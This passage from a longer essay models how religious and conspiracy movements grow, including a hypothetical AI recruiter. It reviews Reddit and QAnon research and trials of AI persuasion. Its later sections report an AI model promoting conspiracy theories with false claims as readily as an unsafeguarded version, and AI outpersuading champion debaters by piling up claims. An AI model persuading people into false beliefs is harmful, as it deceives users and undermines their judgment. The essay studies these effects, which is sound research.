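Stewart (2022), in *The End of Growth?*, blames the failed projections on the assumption that birth rates, conversions and retention would all stay constant. Missionaries averaged seven or eight converts a year each in the 1980s but fewer than four in the late 2010s. Even the record number of conversions in 2025 was only about 2 percent of the 17.9 million members that The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints (2026) reports. Stark's lower projection, growth of 30 percent a decade from 1985, hasn't failed yet. It implies about 17 million members by now, and the church is slightly ahead of that because it grew fast in the early years.

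### Hayward's three groups

A constant growth rate can't explain why growth slows down. John Hayward, a mathematician at the University of South Wales, looked for an explanation in the mathematics of epidemics. In Hayward (2018), *Mathematical Modeling of Church Growth*, a revision of a 1999 paper, he divides a population into three groups:

- *U*, the unbelievers, all of whom are open to conversion;
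- *A*, the enthusiasts, who are the believers who recruit;
- *B*, the inactive believers, who belong to the church but make no converts.

The total population is *N* = *U* + *A* + *B*.

Enthusiasts recruit only until they run out of friends outside the church, get busy with work inside it or lose their zeal. Some converts never recruit, because they are shy, know few people or joined to please a husband or wife. Hayward thinks fewer than one in ten members of a conventional church are enthusiasts.

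Three more quantities describe recruitment. *C* is the number of people an enthusiast would convert over their active period if everyone they met were an unbeliever. *τ* (tau) is the average length of that period, and *g* is the fraction of converts who become enthusiasts.

An enthusiast surrounded by unbelievers would make *C*/*τ* converts a year. But enthusiasts also meet people who already believe, and only a share *U*/*N* of the population is still available. Together, then, the enthusiasts make (*C*/*τ*) × (*U*/*N*) × *A* converts a year. Meanwhile *A*/*τ* of them stop recruiting. Writing d*U*/d*t* for the yearly change in *U*, and likewise for the others, we get Hayward's three equations:

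d*U*/d*t* = −(*C*/*τ*) × (*U*/*N*) × *A*

d*A*/d*t* = *g* × (*C*/*τ*) × (*U*/*N*) × *A* − *A*/*τ*

d*B*/d*t* = (1 − *g*) × (*C*/*τ*) × (*U*/*N*) × *A* + *A*/*τ*

The three changes add up to zero, because in this version nobody is born, dies or leaves the church.

Suppose 1,000 enthusiasts live among a very large number of unbelievers. Each stays active for two years and makes 2.4 converts in that time, and half of the converts become enthusiasts. In the first year, the original enthusiasts make about 1,200 converts, of whom 600 become enthusiasts. About 500 of the original enthusiasts stop recruiting, so the number of enthusiasts rises by about 100.

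### When growth stops

Among unbelievers who are all still open to conversion, an enthusiast produces *g* × *C* new enthusiasts over their full active period. This is the reproduction number, *R*, which in the example is 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.2. Hayward (2010), in *Church Growth via Enthusiasts and Renewal*, notes that it is the same as the R0 that epidemiologists use to measure the strength of an epidemic.

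Putting *R* into the second equation gives

d*A*/d*t* = (*A*/*τ*) × (*R* × *U*/*N* − 1)

The number of enthusiasts rises while *R* × *U*/*N* is above one and falls when it is below one. With *R* at 1.2, the decline begins when *U*/*N* drops below 1/1.2, or about 83 percent. By then the church has converted only a sixth of the population. It keeps growing for a while because the remaining enthusiasts still make converts, but each group of recruits is smaller than the one before.

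To find where growth ends, we can divide the second equation by the first and integrate. If the church starts very small, the share of the population that it has converted by the end, *z*, satisfies

*z* = 1 − e^(−*Rz*)

where e is about 2.718. The solutions for a few values of *R* are:

| *R* | Share converted by the end |
|---|---|
| 1 or less | Almost none |
| 1.1 | 18% |
| 1.2 | 31% |
| 1.5 | 58% |
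| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 94% |

With *R* at 1.2, 69 percent of the population never convert. This version of Hayward's model assumes that every unbeliever is open to the message. Growth stops because the church runs out of recruiters, not because people resist. A low ceiling on a movement's growth therefore isn't enough to show that people are hard to persuade.

If only 10 percent of the population is open to the message, and enthusiasts can't tell who those people are, then *R* × *U*/*N* is 1.2 × 0.1 = 0.12. A hundred enthusiasts produce 12 more, who produce one or two, and recruiting dies out. If the enthusiasts could meet only the open tenth, they would convert 31 percent of it, or about 3 percent of the population.

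Starting with more enthusiasts makes little difference to a church's final size. In *A Dynamical Model of Church Growth and its Application to Contemporary Revivals*, Hayward simulated a church that already included half the population, with each enthusiast able to make three converts among unbelievers. The church grew to 82 percent of the population when 5 percent of its members began as enthusiasts, and more slowly to 79 percent when only 0.2 percent did. Making each recruiter slightly more effective can matter much more, especially if it raises the reproduction number from just below one to just above it.

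### Welsh revivals and shrinking churches

Hayward's best-documented case is the Welsh revival of 1904–05, in which about 100,000 people joined churches in little more than a year. Church membership rose from 48.94 percent of Welsh adults in 1904 to 53.43 percent at the end of 1905. *R* had to be almost 2 before the number of enthusiasts could grow, because about half of adults were already in church. Hayward estimated *R* at 2.008, assuming that one church member in a thousand was an enthusiast at the start of 1905 and that half of all converts became enthusiasts. Since 51 percent of adults were still outside the churches, each enthusiast produced about 1.03 new ones.

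Hayward also estimated that an enthusiast stayed active for only 0.8 weeks. That seems very short, though churches met every day and a new convert might bring a friend within days. He suggests that people may have recruited in several short bursts instead.

This shows that the model can reproduce the revival, but it is a weak test. The data are little more than two membership figures, and Hayward had to guess how many enthusiasts there were at the start and how many converts joined them. In his earlier paper, he found that if only a tenth of converts became active, the same figures implied about 18 potential converts per enthusiast and an active period of about a month. He also fitted the model to a revival in Nagaland, in north-east India, where Baptist numbers rose from 130,000 in 1976 to about 200,000 in 1982. Assuming that every convert became active, he estimated about two potential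 converts per enthusiast over roughly a month.

The model could also explain how new technology helps a revival. In 1994 worshippers at a church near Toronto's airport began fainting, shaking and showing extreme emotion, and the "Toronto Blessing" spread to churches around the world. Similar events had been widespread in Argentina without spreading worldwide. Hayward thinks email and the first church websites may have made the difference by giving each enthusiast more contacts. But newspapers also covered it, and his attendance figures were patchy. When a reader asked about Facebook, Turchin said he might be wrong but doubted that new technology had changed religious conversion much, because people don't get religion from a newspaper, television or a blog.

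Hayward has also applied the model to shrinking churches. The Tablet (2022) reported his estimates that *R* was between 0.9 and 1 for the Church of England and for Catholics in Britain, and below 0.75 for some others, including the churches of Wales and Scotland. A church whose *R* stays below one should eventually disappear. Yet Psephizo's *Is the Church of England growing at last?* cites official figures showing that Church of England attendance rose in 2025 for the fifth year running. Those five years began during the pandemic, when many churches were closed, so people coming back may account for much of the rise.

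Members can also regain their zeal, which Hayward left out at first. He later added "renewal", in which enthusiasts revive inactive believers, and found that it makes rapid growth easier to start. *A deterministic model for church growth with internal revival* finds that a church with this kind of revival can survive even when *R* is below one, so an estimate of *R* from membership figures is not enough to tell whether a church will die out.

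### Adding people who leave

Over decades, births, deaths and departures matter. In *Limited Enthusiasm with Reversion*, the simplest long-term version of the model, inactive believers leave at a steady rate and immediately become open to conversion again. If *R* is above one, the church grows rapidly, overshoots, then shrinks to a steady share of the population.

That share follows from the condition for growth. The number of enthusiasts holds steady only when *R* × *U*/*N* equals one, so the unbelieving share must settle at 1/*R* and the church at 1 − 1/*R*. With *R* at 1.2, the church ends up with about 17 percent of the population, compared with 31 percent when nobody left. The rate of leaving doesn't affect the final share here, because each person who leaves can be recruited again.

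That stops being true in the fuller versions of the model. *Limited Enthusiasm with Demographics Details* adds births and deaths and divides unbelievers into those who are open and those who have hardened against the church. Some people harden after a bad experience as members, and some soften with time. *Results of the Limited Enthusiasm Model with Demographics* reports that higher losses raise the value of *R* needed for rapid growth, and that losing members' children matters a great deal when gains and losses are nearly equal. The overshoot could produce a series of revivals, each weaker than the one before, but in Wales the later revivals were the most intense.

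### A recruiter that never tires

The recruiters in Hayward's model are all human. He wrote that recruiting through mass media "would be better modelled separately", and later listed it as a possible extension, mentioning countries where the church is illegal and relies on radio broadcasts. An AI that tried to convert people could be a recruiter of this kind.

Unlike an enthusiast, an AI persuader would never tire and would not need its converts to recruit anyone. The second difference matters more. In *Modelling Church Growth*, Hayward (2001) examined a church whose members never lose their enthusiasm and found that, if some people leave, membership still levels off below the whole population. Such a church dies out if its members leave faster than they can replace themselves, because it relies on converts to recruit.

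Suppose instead that an AI converts a fraction *a* of the unconverted people each year, and that a fraction *l* of its converts lose their belief each year and can then convert again. (This *a* has nothing to do with Hayward's *A*.) If *c* is the converted share of the population, the AI gains *a* × (1 − *c*) each year and loses *l* × *c*. The share stops changing when the two are equal, which gives

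*c* = *a*/(*a* + *l*)

| Unconverted people who convert each year (*a*) | Final share if 10% of converts leave each year | Final share if 50% leave each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 9% | 2% |
| 5% | 33% | 9% |

These figures are only illustrative. Nobody has measured *a* for any AI, and it would presumably be much smaller for total converts than for verbal ones. With *a* at 1 percent and yearly losses of 10 percent, the AI would take about six years to get halfway to its eventual 9 percent.

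The long-run share of converts depends only on the ratio of the conversion rate to the loss rate, so halving the loss rate raises it as much as doubling the conversion rate. Most of the London recruits Barker studied left within two years, which implies a loss of roughly 30 percent a year or more. At a 30 percent loss rate, if an AI converted 1 percent of people a year, the share of converts would level off at about 3 percent.

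A constant rate of loss is a simplification, because new members often leave quickly and the rest may stay for decades. The share of the population an AI holds depends on how long converts stay on average. If every convert left after one year, an AI with *a* at 1 percent would hold about 1 percent of the population. If nine in ten left after a year but the rest stayed for fifty, the average stay would be 5.9 years and the AI would hold between 5 and 6 percent. A small core of lasting believers could therefore add more to the total than the large number who soon leave.

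The threshold in Hayward's model disappears here. A human movement shrinks when each recruiter produces fewer than one replacement, but the AI keeps making converts even if none of them recruits anyone. It could also sustain a movement that would otherwise die out. Suppose that 10 percent of converts leave each year, and that each would bring in an average of 0.8 others before leaving if the population were wholly open. Without the AI, the movement would die out. If only the AI recruited, with *a* at 1 percent, the movement would reach 9 percent of the population. If both the AI and the converts recruited, it would reach about 21 percent.

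The AI still loses converts, and it can still convert only people who are open to the message. If only a tenth of the population is open, and the AI converts 1 percent of the unconverted people in that tenth each year, its final share of the population falls from 9 percent to 0.9 percent. The same limit would stop a human movement with *R* at 1.2 from spreading at all. The open share could also shrink if former converts hardened against the message, as some people who leave churches do, and the AI would then gradually run out of people it could convert.

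## Whether online conspiracy communities escaped the limits

Jehovah's Witnesses preach for thousands of hours for each person they baptize, partly because so many people aren't at home. On the internet, a believer can reach a stranger on another continent by typing a reply. Online conspiracy communities are therefore an earlier test of what happens when contacting strangers takes almost no effort. If movements stayed small because strangers were hard to reach, these communities should have grown enormously.

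A conspiracy theory blames events on a few powerful people plotting in secret. Most people who accept one carry on with their lives, so they have changed an opinion without converting. But some come to see plots behind nearly everything. This resembles the change Snow and Machalek described, in which a person comes to explain the whole world by a single cause.

### Replies from strangers

Reddit is a discussion site with more than a million forums, and r/conspiracy is its largest for conspiracy theories. For *What Makes People Join Conspiracy Communities?* (Phadke, Samory and Mitra, 2020), two people read posts from 657 forums that might be similar to r/conspiracy and agreed that 56 were, including one for people who think the earth is hollow.

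In total, 740,093 people had posted in at least one of the 56 forums. To exclude casual posters, the researchers kept only long-standing Reddit users who went on to post more than the typical member. That left 30,325 future members. The researchers matched each one with somebody who had started on Reddit in the same month, posted about as much and used similar forums, but never posted in any of the 56. The comparison group had only 29,098 people because some were the best match for more than one future member. The researchers then compared what both groups had written in the six months before the future member joined, about six million posts and comments.

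The best predictor of joining was direct exchanges with existing members elsewhere on Reddit. An exchange meant only that one person had replied to the other, perhaps in a thread about football. On average, about 6 percent of a person's exchanges were with members. For someone one standard deviation higher, at about 11 percent, the odds of being a future member were nearly five times as high, other things being equal. The regression coefficients give these multipliers:

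| One standard deviation more of | Odds of being a future member multiply by |
|---|---|
| Exchanges with members, as a share of all exchanges | 4.9 |
| Negative tone | 2.4 |
| Similarity to what people write in conspiracy forums | 1.8 |
| Members, as a share of everyone the person exchanged replies with | 1.4 |
| Posts that other users voted down | 1.2 |
| Posts that moderators removed | 1.1 |

Phadke and colleagues conclude that exchanges with members and rejection elsewhere were the most important social precursors of joining, and that both predicted it better than individual traits did. This is right about exchanges but overstates the role of rejection. A negative tone predicted joining much better than being voted down did. Rejection was also rare, with moderators removing about two posts in a thousand. Someone who gets voted down may already be writing the kind of thing that r/conspiracy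 welcomes, in which case the belief led to the rejection.

Evidence from outside Reddit also suggests that rejection has a modest effect. In *Does Lower Psychological Need Satisfaction Foster Conspiracy Belief?*, Albath, Greifeneder and colleagues (2024) followed 55,269 New Zealanders over three years. People who felt less belonging or less control over their lives tended to believe more conspiracy theories. But when a person's sense of belonging or control declined, their belief changed only a little.

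Using individual traits alone, the Reddit model correctly distinguished future members from their matches 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Adding the social measures raised its accuracy to 73 percent. So contact matters, but many people with a lot of contact never joined, and others joined with little.

Most of these exchanges were much less personal than the friendships and family ties in the older studies, since a Reddit user may know only the username of the person who replied. Future members also tended to receive more replies from members than they sent. This could be recruitment, though the researchers couldn't tell whether members did it on purpose.

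### People who were already looking

*Pathways to conspiracy* (Klein, Clutton and Dunn, 2019) used Reddit comments from 2007 to 2015 to study 15,370 people who went on to post in r/conspiracy. Each was matched with someone who had made their first Reddit comment in the same forum within a day of them. Before posting in r/conspiracy, the future posters were 2.4 times as likely as their matches to have taken part in politics forums, and they had written five times as many comments there. They wrote more about crime, stealing and power, and less about friends and affection. They showed no more fear than their matches and hardly any more anger.

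The two groups wrote alike inside the politics forums, so much of the overall difference in language came from where people had chosen to post. Klein and his co-authors concluded that people look for sympathetic company and don't find it only by chance. In The Conversation, they use the psychologist David Funder's example of a kind of bar that may produce fights at closing time, but where only certain people choose to drink.

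One weakness is that the future posters had written more comments than their matches, a median of 743 compared with 300, and a person who comments more will turn up in more forums. Phadke and her co-authors avoided this problem by matching people on how much they posted.

The two studies are compatible. Someone with a growing interest in secret power picks forums that members of r/conspiracy also use, and then gets replies from them. Phadke's team matched people on the forums they used before the six months began, but an interest that grew during those months could have led people both to talk with members and to join r/conspiracy.

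Researchers have similarly argued over whether YouTube's recommendations lead viewers from ordinary videos to extreme ones, as many people believe. *Systematic review*, a 2022 survey, found that six of seven studies implicated the recommendations in pathways to extremist content. In one of the studies, which tracked real viewers, 9.2 percent had watched at least one video from an extremist channel.

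Later work found weaker effects. *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023) used automated accounts that kept following recommendations. The videos offered to the most right-wing accounts moved only from 0.77 to 0.79 on a scale from −1 (far left) to +1 (far right), but those accounts started near the end of the scale and had little room to move further right.

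Studies of real audiences are more informative, because a recommendation has no effect on someone who ignores it. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025) summarises several of them. Few people watch extreme videos, and those who do mostly subscribe to the channels that make them. People also often reach political videos through links on other sites. This suggests that viewers largely choose what they watch, although recommendations may have introduced some subscribers to those channels.

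### Who went deeper and who drifted away

In *Pathways through Conspiracy*, Phadke, Samory and Mitra (2022) followed 36,314 people who had each written at least 20 comments in r/conspiracy over a year or more. They split everything a person wrote on Reddit after their first comment there into ten equal parts and measured how much of each part was posted in conspiracy forums. Each person's involvement followed one of four paths, staying high, rising, falling or staying low.

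People whose involvement was high or rising picked up the forums' private vocabulary, such as "haarp", the name of an American military project that believers suspect of controlling the weather. They commented repeatedly in threads with few other participants. They also moved toward forums that discuss all kinds of conspiracies, contrary to the popular picture of an obsession that keeps narrowing.

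People who drifted away had often been very active at first. But compared with those who stayed, they learned less of the community's vocabulary, talked in threads with a wider mix of people, and kept to particular topics. Someone who only doubts the moon landings can lose interest in the topic without having to rethink their other beliefs.

All this is correlation, and the study can't give a rate of loss because it excluded anyone who left within a year. Before some final exclusions, the later study found 42,225 people with 20 comments in r/conspiracy over at least a year. That is about one for every 18 of the 740,093 people who had ever posted in the 56 forums, though the comparison is very rough because the two counts cover different forums and periods. If the ratio is even roughly right, most people who tried these communities did not become regulars, much as most of Barker's workshop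 guests never joined.

Phadke (2023), in *Towards Analyzing Online Communities of Problematic Information*, also interviewed former believers. Simon, who found the forums Reddit and 4chan at about 12, said the humour and culture drew him in because "I was literally becoming a part of it". Karen joined QAnon out of solidarity with other believers on Facebook. When Marc publicly gave up his belief in the Illuminati, a supposed secret society that runs the world, his former friends harassed him badly enough to affect his mental health. So people who met online could offer company and also make leaving painful. The interviews can't show how common either experience is.

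### Has conspiracy belief risen?

In one survey, 73 percent of Americans said conspiracy theories were "out of control", and in another 77 percent blamed social media and the internet for their growth. In *Have beliefs in conspiracy theories increased over time?*, Uscinski, Enders and colleagues (2022) repeated old survey questions word for word to test whether belief had grown. In the United States, seven of 46 conspiracy theories and related false claims had gained believers, 17 had lost them and 22 showed no significant change. In six European countries, only one of 35 comparisons between 2016 and 2018 showed a rise, from 1 to 3 percent for Holocaust denial in Sweden.

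Many of the first surveys date from after 2010, when social media already existed, so they can't show what the internet did. Ten of the American questions go back to before 2000:

| Belief | Share at first survey | Share in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| More than one man was behind President Kennedy's assassination | 50% (1966) | 56% |
| The government faked the moon landings | 6% (1995) | 10% |
| The government is hiding evidence of UFOs or alien visits | 49% (1996) | 50% |
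| AIDS is a systematic destruction of minorities | 16% (1995) | 15% |
| A conspiracy killed Robert Kennedy | 48% (1981) | 43% |
| Roosevelt knew about the attack on Pearl Harbor in advance | 31% (1991) | 19% |
| Police framed O.J. Simpson | 34% (1995) | 11% |
| A conspiracy killed Martin Luther King | 59% (1981) | 33% |
| There is a national conspiracy to kill police | 44% (1970) | 16% |
| Reagan's campaign delayed the release of hostages in Iran | 43% (1991) | 12% |

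Only the first two rose by more than chance would explain, and six fell. Some of the falls are less impressive than they look. For example, pollsters asked about O.J. Simpson in the month of his acquittal, when public interest was high and bound to fade. Uscinski and his co-authors found that newer theories tended to start with fewer believers, which counts against the idea that they replaced the old ones. They also asked from 2012 to 2021 about a general suspicion that secret groups run the world, and it did not rise, though they couldn't rule out that the most suspicious people had stopped answering surveys.

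A flat total could hide a lot of turnover if as many people took up a theory as dropped it. *People do change their beliefs about conspiracy theories—but not often* tested this by asking 498 Australians and New Zealanders about ten theories every month for six months in 2021. About 91 percent of the variation was between people, and very little came from anyone changing their mind. However, Pisl, Volavka and Vevera (2023) found in *Unreliable conspiracies* that Czech medical students gave unstable answers about Covid theories two months apart, although their average hardly moved. Some of that instability may come from careless answering rather than changes of belief.

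Losing power does seem to make people more suspicious. In a survey panel that UW-Madison followed from late 2024 to spring 2026, Republicans became less conspiratorial after winning national power while Democrats became more so, even though both had the same internet throughout.

### How many people believe in QAnon

QAnon emerged in 2017. Its followers believed that a government insider was sending them coded messages about President Trump's secret war on a ring of Satanic child traffickers. Estimates of its size depend heavily on which question pollsters ask.

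Uscinski's team asked people directly whether they were believers in QAnon. The Public Religion Research Institute (PRRI) does not mention QAnon in its questions. *QAnon Beliefs and Believers* explains that PRRI asks about three statements: that a storm will soon sweep away the elites and restore the rightful leaders, that patriots may have to resort to violence, and that Satan-worshipping paedophiles control the government, the media and finance.

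| Question | Date | Share of Americans |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you a believer in QANON?" | August 2019 | 5% |
| The same | May 2021 | 6% |
| PRRI's three statements | March 2021 | 14% |
| The same | March 2022 | 18% |
| The same | 2023 | 23% |

The 2022 figure is from PRRI's *QAnon Beliefs Have Increased Since 2021*, and the 2023 figure is from the Freedom From Religion Foundation (FFRF), an advocacy group that cites PRRI. The share who rejected all QAnon beliefs fell from 40 percent to 30 percent in the first year.

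PRRI's method probably counts many people who have never followed QAnon. Someone might expect a storm for religious reasons, or think violence may be necessary, without having heard of the coded messages. The method may also count people who don't agree with all three statements. Across the 2021 surveys, 16 percent agreed with the least popular statement, the one about paedophiles, and The Salt Lake Tribune (2022) reports that 16 percent counted as believers. If believers had to agree with all three, these figures would match only if everyone who accepted the paedophile statement also accepted the other two.

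The direct question may instead miss some followers, because they dislike the label or don't want to admit to it, especially after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. The true share of followers may be above 6 percent, but 23 percent is better read as the share who find such ideas plausible. Basil (2026), in *Do they really believe that?*, argues that agreement in a survey can mean anything from a passing reaction to a lasting worldview, and proposes also asking how certain people are and whether they had heard the claim before. Even that would identify verbal converts at most, because none of these questions covers whether people gave QAnon their time or money.

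### After January 2021

Trump left office on 20 January 2021 without the mass arrests that QAnon followers expected. Groups that depend on one person's private revelations have usually done badly after a failed prediction, yet PRRI's research director said a year later that QAnon theories were "not losing popularity over time".

The surveys are weak evidence that the movement itself survived. PRRI began asking only in March 2021, so it has no figure from before the failure. Its statement about the storm also gives no date, so someone could agree in any year that a storm is coming "soon". The closest before-and-after comparison comes from Uscinski's team, which asked whether elites in government and Hollywood run a child-trafficking ring. In October 2020, 35 percent agreed, and in May 2021, 34 percent did. The idea evidently outlasted the disappointment, but many who held it had never been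 followers. On a scale from 0 to 100, average warmth toward the QAnon movement fell from 21 in July 2019 to 16 in May 2021.

Platforms were banning some of these communities at about the same time. Reddit closed r/greatawakening, a QAnon forum, before 2020. In their 2022 paper, Phadke and colleagues cite two studies that found bans effective and one that didn't. Bans don't explain why people in the paper's own data drifted away, because the banned conspiracy forums had supplied less than 0.2 percent of the comments.

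Some people who lose a forum look for another. One alternative was Voat, a barely moderated imitation of Reddit that had its own greatawakening community. *Why Conspiracy Theory Communities Endure* (Batzdorfer, Samory and Banisch, 2026) studied 2.1 million posts by 2,711 Voat users. Regular posters kept posting largely regardless of whether others voted them up or down. In most communities, habitual posters tended to leave sooner, but this tendency was weaker in conspiracy communities. The record ends in December 2020, when Voat closed.

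A ban could therefore reduce a movement's reach without changing its core members' minds. Newcomers would no longer come across it while reading about something else, but committed members would follow it to the next site. Testing this would require tracing a banned forum's members across platforms and counting how many quit altogether, which none of these studies did.

### Contact became cheap, but patience did not

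Easy contact online clearly extended the reach of conspiracy communities. Someone who thinks the earth is hollow might once have gone a lifetime without meeting another believer, but can now find a forum of them in a minute. Most members had presumably never met, so the network limit no longer confined these communities to their members' friends and neighbours.

There is much less evidence that the share of people converted among those reached went up. Belief in the general population stayed roughly flat, and the people who joined were often already moving toward these beliefs. The internet may mainly have connected existing believers. It also gave their critics the same free access to strangers.

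However, a national survey could easily miss a large rise in the number of people who convert completely. Suppose the share of Americans who devote their lives to a conspiracy theory rose from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. That would be roughly 300,000 more people, but only about two more in a survey of 2,000. There is also no good figure for how long people stay involved, because the Reddit studies left out those who quit early.

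Supporters of the labour argument can also say that the internet tested only part of it. The internet made it easy to reach strangers, but a member of r/conspiracy still had to write every reply, and few would spend fifty hours answering one person's doubts, as an AI could. Sceptics can answer that anyone who wanted fifty hours of conspiracy videos could already watch them for free, and few people did. But a video can't respond to a viewer's objections, as Miss Lee did to Lester's.

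A platform could settle part of this by hiding existing members' replies from a random selection of users and then following everyone for several years, including people who never joined or soon left. If the users who saw fewer replies joined just as often, the exchanges in Phadke's data mostly reflected an interest people already had. The researchers would also have to ask what members had given up for the cause, since comment counts don't show whether someone is a total convert or just enjoys arguing.

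## How far AI conversations change minds, and how often they take place

Randomised trials with well over 100,000 people have tested how far talking with an AI changes people's minds. In nearly all of these trials, researchers paid people to have the conversation, so the results show how persuasive an AI can be once somebody is listening. One field experiment from late 2026 also measured how often such conversations take place.

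### AI against champion debaters

Hackenburg and colleagues asked British adults to rate a policy from 0 to 100. They then connected each person to an AI or a human persuader, without saying which, for a typed conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The four experiments, one of them about charitable giving, included 18,978 conversations.

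The researchers tried hard to find humans who could win. They ran a three-week tournament among 1,154 ordinary people and kept the best 87. They hired 19 professional canvassers, who had typically each held about 10,000 conversations. They recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policies, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

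| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 |
| Champion debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points. Forty-three of the debaters then received coaching, in which they practised against the same AI and looked up what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made about 50% more checkable claims, but their results did not improve by more than chance would explain. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

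Among people who had opposed the policy at the start, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to various groups of humans. A move from 45 to 55 is enough to count as a switch, so these people were not necessarily converts. Even when the persuaders were ordinary people, about a quarter or more of opponents ended up supporting the policy, though the average shifted by less than five points. Many of those opponents must have started close to the middle, or crossed it without much persuasion.

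### The number of facts

The AI wrote 294 words per message and replied within a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness.

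*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* had already pointed to the same cause, in a study of 19 AI models, 707 political issues and 76,977 people. Models told to provide facts and evidence persuaded people more than models that told stories or appealed to moral values. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

Giving the model information about the person added only about 0.4 points on average. Mercier had taken this kind of tailoring more seriously than other worries about AI, so the small effect slightly supports the sceptics. But in every conversation the model also adapts to what the person types, even without this information, and the comparison doesn't measure how much that adds to persuasion.

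Slowing the AI down also changed the length of what it said and the number of claims it made, so the experiment can't show which of the three mattered. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, separated the components of a debunking conversation more carefully. In their study, 2,193 American adults each described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. An AI then argued against the theory.

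| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI informs without trying to persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Person knows that the AI will try to change their mind | 9.1 |
| AI uses no evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version differed from the standard one by more than chance would explain, though the groups were too small to rule out differences of several points in the others. Halving the length did not detectably weaken the effect, which suggests that a few facts addressing the person's own reasons may be as persuasive as many.

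In a second experiment, the full conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points, and a conversation about something unrelated lowered it by 1.4. A single message that answered the person's stated reasons had about 79 percent of the effect of the full conversation. The back-and-forth therefore seems to add rather little when the aim is to change one opinion, although Lester kept raising objections for weeks and Miss Lee kept answering them.

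### False beliefs that an AI strengthened

People were poor at judging whether the claims they heard were true. In the contest with the debaters, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people who had heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up. This fits poorly with Mercier's theory of open vigilance, though checking a statistic mid-conversation is harder than judging a neighbour's gossip.

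Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether an AI could push people into false beliefs as easily as out of them. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI argued for it or against it. In three of their experiments they used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o:

| Model | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against |
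|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 points | 12.1 points |
| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard, with an instruction to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |

The standard model promoted conspiracy theories as readily as the one without safeguards. A later model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused. The instruction to be accurate cut the share of plainly false claims in favour of the theories from 23 percent to 6 percent and removed most of the effect. But well-chosen true statements still moved people by several points.

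Although the averages in the first experiment were similar, 16 percent of the people who heard the case against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 percent of those who heard the case for one. The new beliefs were also easy to remove, as a second AI conversation that corrected the false claims left average belief nearly six points below where it had started. The AI's case for a theory had little effect on the social media posts that participants drafted, whereas its case against one had a large effect. Human movements depend on converts who recruit others, and these conversations apparently produced few such converts.

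One participant was unsure whether the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and rated the idea at 49. During the conversation with the AI, they wrote that people needed to stand up to those in power, and afterwards they rated the idea at 99. After the correction, they rated it at 10. Someone who saw only the second rating might have thought this person had converted.

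Firmer beliefs also weakened, but less. In *Just the Facts*, people who called their theory very or extremely important to their understanding of the world lowered their rating by about eight points. Between 16 and 23 percent of believers ended up thinking their theory was more likely false than true.

Costello and colleagues also asked whether friends and family shared the belief, and found no reliable sign that shared beliefs were harder to change. I think this is only weak evidence against the idea that personal ties sustain a belief. Among the quarter of people whose friends and family agreed with them most, the conversation lowered belief by 7.3 points compared with the control group, a little over half the average effect of about 13. The sample may have been too small to show whether that difference was real.

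### Signatures and donations

Total converts give money, time and labour, so trials that measure actions come closer to measuring conversion than trials that measure ratings. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity.

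*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, using real petitions on subjects from nuclear disarmament to the treatment of pigs. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate page and accept updates from the organisation behind the petition. A conversation of about seven minutes with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

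Facts about the issue did a lot to change opinions but were the least effective of eight ways of getting signatures. They raised signing by 16.2 points, while an AI that was free to combine all the methods raised it by 23.7. In general, the versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. One experiment compared only 15 versions and the other only eight, so a moderate connection between changing opinions and collecting signatures could have gone unnoticed.

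The AI also changed opinions mostly among people who did not yet support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. Political scientists call getting existing supporters to act mobilisation. In Lofland and Stark's terms, the AI was getting verbal converts to perform a very small deed. Miss Lee got her five followers, who already agreed with her, to do far more when she moved in among them. A movement has to change opinions and get people to act on them, and an AI that is good at the first could still be poor at the second.

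All these actions took little sacrifice or effort. The donors gave away money the researchers had just handed them, and a petition takes a minute to sign.

### What is left after some months

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that between 36 and 42 percent of the original effect remained one month after the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with their participants after five to ten months, usually ten. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. They also gave participants in the charity experiment a new £1 about four and a half months later and found no remaining effect on their donations.

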